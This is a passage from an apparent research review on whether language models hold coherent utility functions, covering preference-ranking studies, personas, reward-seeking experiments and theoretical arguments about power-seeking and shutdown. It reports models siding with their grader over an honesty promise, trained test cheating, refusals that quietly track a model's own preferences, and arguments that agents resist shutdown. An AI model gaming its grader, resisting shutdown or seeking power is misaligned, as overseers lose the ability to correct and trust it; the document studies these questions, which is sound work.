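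Something close to this happened with Grok. In one block, it ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of the seven wrongs and sponsoring a bake sale for a husband's rival team as the least bad. When the researchers reversed the order within each pair, the squirrel fell to sixth place and the bake sale rose to third. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the trios that violated it, in 26 of the 30 combinations of a model and a severity block. In eight of the 30, it changed whether the choices fitted a weak ranking.

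A model might reasonably rank loyalty above fairness in one block and below it in another, because the blocks describe different wrongs. Wasson and colleagues also relied on human judgments of which principle each wrong violates and how severe it is. Neither point explains the order effects, because both versions of a prompt contain the same two wrongs.

### A ranking that only the average has

The results changed when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. Four of the five models now fitted both a weak ranking and a mixture of rankings, and all four placed violations of physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 separate sets did. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact. They say the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones, but in their detailed results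 GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches its ranking in one of the six blocks.

Averaging a model's choices over different orders of the options can make them fit a mixture of rankings even when the choices under each order don't. Suppose that with one order, a model always picks the charity over the opera house, always picks the opera house over the bank, and picks the charity over the bank half the time. With the other order, it always picks the opera house over the charity and the bank over the opera house, and again splits evenly between the charity and the bank. No mixture of rankings fits either set of choices. But the average is an even split for every pair, which fits a mixture in which all six rankings are equally likely.

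If every set fits a mixture, their average does too, because it is a mixture of all the rankings involved. Averaged data can therefore make the mixture model look better than it is for individual prompts, but not worse. By contrast, averaging can either create or destroy a weak ranking, as the three personas show.

### Why the two studies disagree

Chawla and colleagues conclude that models have several rankings, whereas Wasson and colleagues find little evidence for mixtures of rankings and think one ranking usually explains whatever order the choices have. The studies tested different models and mean different things by "one ranking". For example, choice probabilities of 100%, 52% and 71% would fail the test Chawla and colleagues used, but they fit a weak ranking.

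The word "mixture" is similarly ambiguous. Chawla and colleagues test whether a particular kind of mixture predicts new choices better than a single noisy ranking, while Wasson and colleagues test whether any mixture reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. A single ranking with random utility noise counts as a mixture in this broader sense, so if choices fail Wasson and colleagues' test, neither of Chawla and colleagues' models fits them exactly. One of those models could still predict new choices better than the other.

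The data also differ. Chawla and colleagues sampled complete answers, some of which came after a chain of thought, and allowed for sampling error. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the reply. These probabilities contain no sampling error, so even a small deviation can make a set fail. Llama 4 had one decisive set but none that fitted a mixture. This can happen if, for example, the three probabilities in a trio are 99%, 99% and 90%, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.90 is 1.08, which exceeds 1. Such a model has a clear ranking for most practical purposes, and with only ten sampled answers per pair, a researcher would probably miss the violation.

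Pooling probably matters most. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled from both orders and all four versions of the instructions. If a model has one ranking when the charity comes first and another when it comes second, pooling its answers produces a mixture of two rankings. Some of the rankings in their table may therefore be responses to order, wording or an assigned role. Wasson and colleagues found the same thing in their own data, where mixtures rarely fitted single sets but fitted four of the five averages.

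An earlier experiment from the same research group had similar results. Song and colleagues sampled choices between gambles from ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and pooled both orders. Only 11 of 600 tests gave substantial evidence against a transitive model, and all 11 were in versions trained for chat or instructions. The mixture was generally the best description for nine of the ten versions.

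Much of this evidence fits the idea that a model often has one rough ranking for a given prompt, and that the ranking changes when the prompt does. But 24 of the 60 sets of moral choices had no weak ranking even with the order held fixed.

### Whose ranking is it?

If rankings change with the prompt, they may belong to the characters that prompts lead the model to play. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this view with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would settle on an object at the start, but the chatbot only produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its answers.

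Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot maintains a range of possible characters, which each new piece of text narrows. In their account, a character can appear to have preferences, but the system that generates the characters has none. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, similarly argues that a network that plays an agent could equally play one with the opposite goals. On this view, we should expect a mixture of rankings when a prompt leaves the character open.

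Both works mainly describe models trained to predict text, with little further training. Post-training could make one character much more dominant, as Marks and colleagues propose for the Assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a contrary argument by the blogger nostalgebraist, who considers the Assistant an underspecified character that the model has to fill in from other material.

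Measurements of internal activity suggest that the Assistant is a real default, but one that models can readily move away from. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles and recorded their average internal activity in each. In all three models, the roles varied mainly along one dimension, with characters such as ghosts and bards at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was near the evaluators and consultants. Pushing the activity away from that end made the models more likely to stop identifying as an AI and take on another role. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotional conversations and questions about the models' own nature moved them away from it.

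Long sessions can weaken the default persona, even in coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in 23 models from ten organizations, though the amount varied greatly. A single reminder of the intended persona largely reversed it. The drift mostly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, so many of their preferences may have stayed the same.

Training can also leave tendencies that a prompt doesn't remove. *More Than Just Style* (2026) reports on models trained to have particular personality traits and then instructed to show the opposite ones. The effect of the training on their decisions persisted in 73.9% of 138 comparisons and reversed in the rest.

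### Different rankings, shared machinery

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for what personas have in common. They let models choose which of two tasks to do and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's internal activity. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

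The researchers also prompted Gemma to adopt other personas, including an evil one. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. A probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have shown a slightly negative correlation, because the two personas' utilities had a correlation of −0.15. The probe scored harmful tasks below harmless ones when the model was the Assistant and above them when it was the evil persona.

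Gilg and colleagues then changed the model's activity, which Mazeika and colleagues had not done. They added the probe's direction to the activity on one task's text and subtracted it on the other's. Across six personas, switching which task got the addition moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%. This is evidence that, in Gemma, an internal state that tracks how much the current persona favours a task also affects which task it chooses.

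The personas seem to share some machinery for evaluating tasks without sharing a ranking. The researchers looked for a common set of preferences behind all the personas, as we might expect if one hidden agent were playing them, and found no clear sign of one. But the overlap in machinery is partial and may not extend to other models. A similar intervention had no comparable effect in Qwen, and a probe trained on Qwen's Assistant gave almost no information about a version of the model fine-tuned to be sadistic.

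### Utilities that depend on the persona

A natural response is to give each persona its own utility function. This would explain why the Assistant and an opera patron give opposite advice, and why answers pooled across personas can form a cycle. It would also be testable, as long as researchers don't count every prompt as a separate persona. With ten personas and 500 outcomes, for example, 5,000 average utilities would have to predict about 1.2 million pairwise choices.

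Persona-specific utilities wouldn't explain Grok's judgments of the squirrel and the bake sale, because swapping the order of two options doesn't describe a new character. Someone could reply that the new order called up a different persona, but they would need evidence of that change independent of the choices, such as a shift along the axis that Lu and colleagues measured.

These functions also wouldn't predict which persona will appear. A researcher might describe the Assistant's preferences correctly and still mispredict the model's behavior in a long conversation with a distressed user, because the model has drifted away from the Assistant. Predicting the persona requires a separate theory of how training and context select it.

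A combined utility function for the whole model would depend on how often users call up each persona. It might also differ in form from the personas' own utility functions, because a mixture of Thurstonian models need not be Thurstonian, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* points out. If 60% of users talk to the Assistant and 40% to the opera patron, the pooled answers may slightly favor the malaria charity, although neither persona finds the choice close.

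## Do elicited utilities predict what models do elsewhere?

Elicited utilities predict a language model's recommendations much better than they predict how well it performs tasks. Apart from a few free-form questions, the good fits reported so far came from using some forced choices to predict others. The utilities also have to predict what the model does in new contexts, such as when a user wants advice or an essay.

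New contexts also test the causal claim indirectly. If an internal state encodes a value for the malaria donation and causes the model's choices, it should affect behaviour wherever the model predicts that its actions can bring about the donation. If the ranking appears only when someone asks for one, a mechanism specific to that kind of question is more likely.

### Writing for a prize

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models write better when success would lead to an outcome they prefer. They elicited utilities from seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and saving different numbers of people from various religions and countries, or of animals. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, and at least 89% for every model and type of outcome.

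The researchers then had each model enter writing competitions, telling it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the judges picked its text as the best. They wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. The tasks were essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models, which did not see the outcomes, compared the two texts in both orders and could declare a tie.

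More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in a tie. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Even at the top of that interval, the preferred outcome would win only about three more of every 100 pairs than the other outcome, counting ties. None of the 28 model-task combinations showed a reliable advantage.

Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

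| First prompt | Second prompt | Share won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a preferred outcome | Offers a less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeals for maximum effort | Makes no appeal | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offers a harmful outcome | Mentions no outcome | 40.5% |

The appeals to effort had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also lengthened the incident reports by 66 words on average, whereas a preferred outcome lengthened them by less than two.

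Several other explanations also failed. A wider gap in utility between the two prizes did not reliably increase the win rate. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. The models were not already doing their best, because appeals to effort produced texts that easily beat those from the ordinary prompt, while texts written for preferred outcomes were no better than the ordinary ones. In a test of programming ability, the models solved 57.7% of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a less preferred one and 57.3% when offered no prize.

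### Did the models believe the offer?

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that elicited preferences do not act as incentives, and that apparently misaligned ones are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Their results are strong evidence against the predictive claim as applied to writing quality under offers like these. How their results bear on the causal claim depends on the models' beliefs, which the experiment did not measure.

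Suppose a model assigns a utility of U to the prize and 0 to no prize. It gives the offer a probability q of being real, and expects extra effort to raise its chance of winning by d. Let c be the cost of that effort, meaning whatever keeps the model from doing its best by default. An expected-utility maximizer will make the extra effort only if

q · d · U > c.

Let U be 10, d be 0.2 and c be 0.1. If the model is certain the offer is real, the left-hand side is 2 and effort is worthwhile. If it gives the offer a 1% chance of being real, the left-hand side falls to 0.02 and effort isn't worthwhile. The result is the same if the model is certain the offer is real but expects extra effort to raise its chance of winning by only 0.2 percentage points. An experiment that changes only U therefore can't distinguish a model that doesn't value the prize from one that doubts the offer or thinks effort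 won't help.

Such doubts would be reasonable, because there was no sponsor. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* avoids implausible claims in prompts, both because a model may doubt them and because a capable model may recognize a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants.

Two findings suggest that disbelief in the offer is not the whole explanation. Harmful prizes lowered the quality of the writing, even though they were no more real than the others. In the giraffe experiment by Betley and colleagues, swapping the causes that would benefit from a bet changed most models' estimates, although the bet existed only in the prompt. But post-training against harmful requests could make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions harm, whether or not it believes the offer. The giraffe estimate also settled the bet directly, whereas a better essay only improves the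 odds of winning against unknown competitors.

Perhaps models respond to whether an outcome is good or bad, but not to how good it is. For three of the four types of outcome, even the less preferred prize saved lives. The fourth type, policies, partly tests this idea, because the lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide abortion ban and wider use of the death penalty, which a model might consider bad rather than just less good. Even among policies, a wider gap in utility did not significantly improve the writing.

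### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared several kinds of behaviour in the same five models. The table shows how closely each behaviour followed a model's ranking of 72 entities, or 36 for the $100,000. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Behaviour | Correlation with the preference ranking |
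|---|---|
| Recommending one of two entities for a donation | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to advise on donations to an entity | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly when this earns money for an entity | −0.24 to 0.64 |

To measure refusals, the researchers repeated each request until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times. The reasons models gave for refusing also varied with the ranking. When three of the models refused to advise on their most preferred entities, they called the choice a personal decision 96% to 99% of the time. For their least preferred entities, they gave that reason 51% to 61% of the time and more often said that they had to remain neutral. Users who received a refusal could not have known that it was related to the model's ranking of the entity.

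The effects on accuracy were tiny. The model with the strongest correlation answered 88.9% of the reading questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427. Another model showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. The researchers also gave the models tools and set them 53 general research tasks and 16 hacking challenges, with donations at stake for either the model's five favourite entities or its five least favourite. They found no significant differences, but warn that the test could have missed small ones. The judges in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment could also have missed an effect as small as 64 answers in 9,427, so the two studies are compatible.

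These results support the predictive claim for donation advice and for refusals to give it. They provide little support for the causal claim because they are correlations, which Slama and colleagues think probably reflect associations learned from training data. The prompt for advice described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Helpfulness training may also suppress the influence of preferences on task performance, so preferences might matter more in a model with weaker helpfulness training.

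### Inferring costs from medical decisions

A researcher can infer models' priorities from their decisions under uncertainty instead of asking them to rank outcomes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had the condition, and separately asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

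Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of being ill. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 3 and deferring costs 0.5, the expected costs are:

- Diagnosing the illness: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- Ruling it out: 0.2 × 3 = 0.6
- Deferring: 0.5

The model should defer. If it rules out the illness in many cases like this, it must be treating missed illnesses as less costly, or deferring as more costly, than we assumed here. Yamin and colleagues used a random utility model to fit the costs that best explained each model's decisions. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs implied the decision the model made.

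| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers scored them on the same decisions they had used to fit them. Some models also deferred almost every time, which makes their decisions easy to match. When Llama 4 Scout reported its costs for a specific patient, they matched 60.4% of its decisions, almost as many as the fitted costs did.

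Forecasting the effect of a new prompt is a harder test. When the researchers told models to use particular costs, the improvement forecast from the fitted costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. When they told models the true probability of illness, the correlation was −0.26. The models began to act as if deferring had a higher cost, whereas the forecast had assumed that their costs would stay the same. Refitting the costs after the prompt raised the correlation to 0.75, but the refit used the decisions that the forecast was meant to predict.

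The study therefore supports a limited predictive claim for medical decisions. Costs fitted to a model's decisions describe its behaviour better than the model's own description of its priorities does, and they partly predict how it responds to new instructions about costs. But the fitted costs change when the prompt includes a probability. The study also compares them with models' descriptions of their priorities, not with utilities elicited through forced choices, so it doesn't show that those utilities would predict medical decisions badly.

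### From questionnaires to games

A utility function could also fail to transfer because several goals compete in the new context. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* investigates this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The researchers gave the models 15 sets of choices like those economists and psychologists use to measure altruism and environmental concern. The models also played three games with a scripted partner. In one, players contributed to a shared fund; in another, their contributions could prevent a loss; and in the third, they drew on a resource that could run out.

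The researchers fitted the same form of utility function to the questionnaires and to each game. It includes a weight for altruism, a. If X is the model's own earnings and Y the partner's, the part of the function that concerns earnings is proportional to

(1 − a)X + aY.

In the questionnaires, the weight a on the partner's earnings was about 0.5 for all three models, so they valued the partner's earnings as much as their own. In the games, a was close to zero. If each contributed token returns 0.5 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, the contributor loses 0.5 and the partner gains 0.8. With a = 0.5, contributing is worth (0.5 × −0.5) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15, so the model should contribute. With a = 0, it is worth −0.5, so the model should keep the token. In the final rounds of all three games, the models earned more for themselves than the utilities from the questionnaires implied.

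Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in another. The researchers gave the models personas with 23 different sets of priorities. They then used the utilities fitted in one game, together with estimates of decision habits such as short-sighted planning and repeating the previous move, to predict choices in another. In most cases, these predictions were at least as accurate as assuming that the models played perfectly according to their instructions. But the utilities varied between games. When the models were told to care only about the environment, the fitted weight on the environment averaged 0.985 in the game about preventing a loss and 0.423 in the game about a shared resource.

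The study supports the predictive claim for transfer between short games with scripted partners, but not for transfer from questionnaires to games. It doesn't support the causal claim, because the researchers transferred utilities and decision habits together and acknowledge that behaviour may not separate the two. They also described each game in only one way, so a model may have kept its tokens because the description resembled games in which people try to win.

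### Internal evidence from task choices

Experiments that change a model's internal activity test the causal claim more directly. The research report *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* studies Gemma-3-27B using much the same method as Gilg and colleagues. The model had to do whichever task it chose, so its choices had consequences.

The researchers trained their linear probe on 10,000 tasks. On new tasks, its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the fitted utilities. The probe might only detect mathematics problems and predict high utilities for them because the model likes mathematics. To test this, the researchers repeatedly trained the probe on 11 of 12 topics and applied it to the remaining one. The correlation fell to 0.82. The same method reached only 0.35 when applied to a numerical summary of each task's text produced by a separate program.

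The probe also tracked changes in the model's preferences. After a prompt such as "You hate cheese", the model chose tasks about cheese less often and the probe gave them lower scores. Across eight new subjects, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. In another test, the researchers wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt, and changed one sentence to add or remove an interest. Out of 50 tasks, the probe ranked the one that matched the interest first in 36 of 40 cases and second in the other four.

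To test whether the probe's direction influences the model's choices, the researchers shifted the model's activations along it, as Gilg and colleagues did, using 300 pairs of tasks between which the model was undecided. This changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17%, while shifting along a random direction had almost no effect. Gilg and colleagues found a much larger effect in the same model.

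This is evidence for the causal claim about task choice in Gemma-3-27B. It doesn't show that the same internal state affects how hard the model works or how it evaluates charities and policies. The researchers found no strong effect when they intervened during open-ended questions such as "how do you feel?" A useful next experiment would be to change the activity on the description of a prize and measure whether the quality of the model's essay changes.

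### Acting on beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tests whether a model wants to please the grader that assigns its reward, which a ranking of charities would not reveal. The researchers trained beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described what the grader and users wanted but not how AI models behave, so that the models could not simply imitate behavior they had read about.

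In early experiments, a model that learned what one party wanted often acted as if the others wanted it too, so behavior aimed at pleasing users could look like behavior aimed at pleasing the grader. The researchers therefore included a second party and gave the two parties opposite wishes, which removes this ambiguity.

Let R₁ be the share of solutions that use list comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't, and R₂ the share when users want them and the grader doesn't. The measure of reward-seeking is

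log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The measure is therefore 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also increased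 during training, while comparisons between other parties changed much less. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's wishes from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This supports a predictive claim in coding tasks, where the simple goal of satisfying the grader predicts how a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs. The evidence is also causal, but only about beliefs, because the researchers did not identify an internal state that values the grader's approval. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. The paper also cites evidence from Anthropic that steering Claude Fable 5 against an internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

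In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) failed to replicate the effect in Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. A null result in one model doesn't refute the findings about o3, but it is evidence that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

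### Why training might spread reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning makes a trait more common if answers with that trait tend to earn higher rewards. Soubki and colleagues show that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, also describes this process. In a simplified version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by its reward and divides by the average reward. The change in a trait's frequency is then

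Δ = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward,

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with the trait earn more than the others.

Suppose a model reasons about what the grader wants in 20% of its answers. These answers get an average reward of 0.9 and the rest get 0.6, so the overall average is 0.66. The covariance between this reasoning and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.048, and dividing it by 0.66 gives an increase of 0.073. After one round of training, the model therefore reasons about the grader in about 27% of its answers, although nobody rewarded it for doing so.

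Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. It is meant to identify which parts of training make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

One such pressure might be the variety of the training. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a developer divides training equally among ten kinds of task. A habit of writing list comprehensions might raise the reward in only one of them, while working out what the grader rewards might raise it in all ten. If each increase is the same size, the second strategy gains ten times as much on average. With only one kind of task, the two strategies could gain equally. In the paper's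 simple mathematical model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first.

These models explain how reward-seeking could spread, but not whether a particular language model values reward. If more varied training favours reward-seeking, a utility function based on the grader's approval should predict behaviour better as developers train models on more kinds of task. The contrast between o3 and Olmo 3 can't confirm this, because the two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training. A better test would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of tasks, using the same total compute, and measure how strongly each copy sides with its grader.

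## Which alignment conclusions need a utility maximizer?

Several well-known predictions about AI risk start by assuming a system that maximizes utility, including the predictions that capable systems will seek power, resist shutdown and protect their goals. The as-if claim supports none of these, because any behaviour, including obedience, maximizes some utility function. They depend on the predictive claim that a utility function over later states of the world will still describe the system when someone tries to switch it off or retrain it. They rarely need the full theory of expected utility, because a system with a few strong preferences about outcomes and some ability to plan could be dangerous without satisfying the theory's axioms.

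### Drives for survival and resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals unless something counteracts these tendencies, which he calls drives. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because then it could play no more chess. It will also try to get more energy and computing power to help it play, regardless of who gets hurt.

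Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. He brings in utility functions later, through a coherence argument about systems that can rewrite themselves. The predictions about the chess robot don't depend on that step. They follow from four simpler premises:

1. The robot prefers futures with more chess.
2. It predicts that it will play less chess if someone turns it off.
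3. It chooses actions by their predicted effect on how much chess it plays.
4. It has no other preference or rule that outweighs this one.

A robot with circular preferences among chess openings could satisfy all four. Expected utility matters when we ask how much risk the robot would take, such as whether it would accept a 5% risk of destruction for a chance to double its computing power. The answer depends on the sizes of the gaps between its utilities.

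For a language model, the third premise needs evidence beyond a good fit to forced choices. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested ranked outcomes consistently but didn't write better essays to bring about the outcomes they preferred.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, focuses on the fourth premise. He separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To support the third claim, we would need to know what else a system cares about and how much.

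### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Nobody knows what goals future systems will have, so Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what most possible goals would favour. Suppose a donation agent can shut down immediately, or stay on and then fund either the malaria charity or the opera house. All three endings are permanent. The table lists every way to assign them utilities of 10, 5 and 0.

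| Shutdown | Malaria charity | Opera house | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six assignments, and the same is true for any three different utilities. Whenever shutdown has the highest utility, swapping that utility with either the malaria charity's or the opera house's makes staying on better. If staying on led to 99 possible endings instead of two, it would be best in 99% of the assignments.

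Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the total reward that an optimal agent can collect from s onwards, γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before it, and E is an average over possible reward functions. Suppose each ending's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Staying on has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two.

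The general theorem applies when the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another. At least as many permutations of the rewards then give the first state more power as give it less. A related result is that agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to avoid any given state that they can't leave. Mathematical models of an agent's task often represent shutdown as such a state.

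In these theorems, utility is a reward assigned to each state, and the agent is optimal for that reward in a finite, fully observable environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal and that developers try to choose good reward functions.

### Power-seeking without maximization

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that decision-makers needn't be optimal to tend to seek power. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function or a training reward. The procedure is retargetable from shutdown to staying on if rearranging the parameter can turn every setting that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. If n rearrangements do this and no two of them produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings favour staying on as favour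 shutdown. In the table, n is 2.

The procedure doesn't have to compare utilities. In one example, it reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the smaller set of outcomes only if the number is 1. But the theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that shuts down regardless of its parameter, because that procedure can't be retargeted.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early reinforcement learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the reward couldn't send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far more of the game, so changing the reward could probably redirect it to many different endings.

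Retargetability is easier to check in a language model agent than utility maximization. An agent that funds whichever charity its user names is retargetable through its prompt, even if no single utility function describes it across sessions. But Turner and Tadepalli's theorem counts possible settings, and users don't write prompts at random. They also distinguish between retargeting an agent's actions and retargeting the outcomes it brings about, and consider retargeting actions less worrying. Developers can train a language model to answer either "A" or "B", but this doesn't show that they can direct it towards any lasting state of the world.

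### What the counts leave out

Thorstad argues that the results depend on how we represent shutdown. Suppose the donation agent can enter "Dreamland", a network of 1,000 states in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and from which it can never return. Staying out of Dreamland leads to only two endings, so most assignments of utility now favour Dreamland. If we trust this count, we can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would treat the 1,000 states as much the same, the number of states isn't a good guide to its choices, and we can learn little about shutdown from the original count.

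He also points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. Likewise, training would have to be equally likely to produce each permutation for the fraction of utility functions that favour staying on to equal the probability that a trained model will favour staying on. This is a strong objection to reading the counts as forecasts, but it has less force if we already have evidence that a particular model pursues an ambitious outcome.

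In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires would have some biases, including towards preserving its desires and leaving less to chance. Such biases can conflict. In a draft of the paper, Gallow explains that an early action that gives the agent more choices later is favoured because it is part of more plans, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. Gallow doesn't know which bias would be stronger in a given decision. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

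Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the argument. It assumes an expected-utility maximizer with an unknown utility function over final outcomes, and counts the agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries over those outcomes. Unless it is indifferent between all outcomes, any such agent will prefer a move that widens this range in every direction, and will accept a small enough risk to make it.

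Few real choices are like this, because most moves open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. The table shows the best expected utility that two agents can get.

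| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

We can't predict which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. We can predict more if the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximizers would find this power attractive unless their prospects were already good or the attempt required a large sacrifice. We can predict much less from this argument if nobody can get close to absolute power.

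Tarsney describes expected-utility maximization as a substantive assumption and doubts that coherence arguments justify it. He also doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones. He adds that power doesn't always come at others' expense. For example, if everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping that another friend proposed, each of them has complete power over the order.

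### Utilities over text and conduct

The arguments about power concern outcomes that an agent can make more or less likely by staying switched on or gaining resources. But the reward that fits every language model, β log π(a|s), gives every text a value of zero. An agent that maximizes it therefore gains nothing by reaching one text instead of another or by producing more replies tomorrow.

We could instead assign random utilities to complete texts and count which behaviour most of the resulting utility functions favour. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about 99,999 of every 100,000 possible texts run to the length limit, so nearly all these functions would favour writing until the limit. Real assistants usually stop much earlier because training has made some texts far more likely than others. Even if the prediction were correct, it would be about the length of replies, not power over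 people.

A utility function over a model's own conduct needn't favour survival. If the function penalises only refusals to stop when asked, an early shutdown doesn't lower the model's utility. But a function that increases with the number of requests the model obeys over its lifetime would give it a reason to keep running and even to provoke more requests, because its future conduct would then be an outcome to promote.

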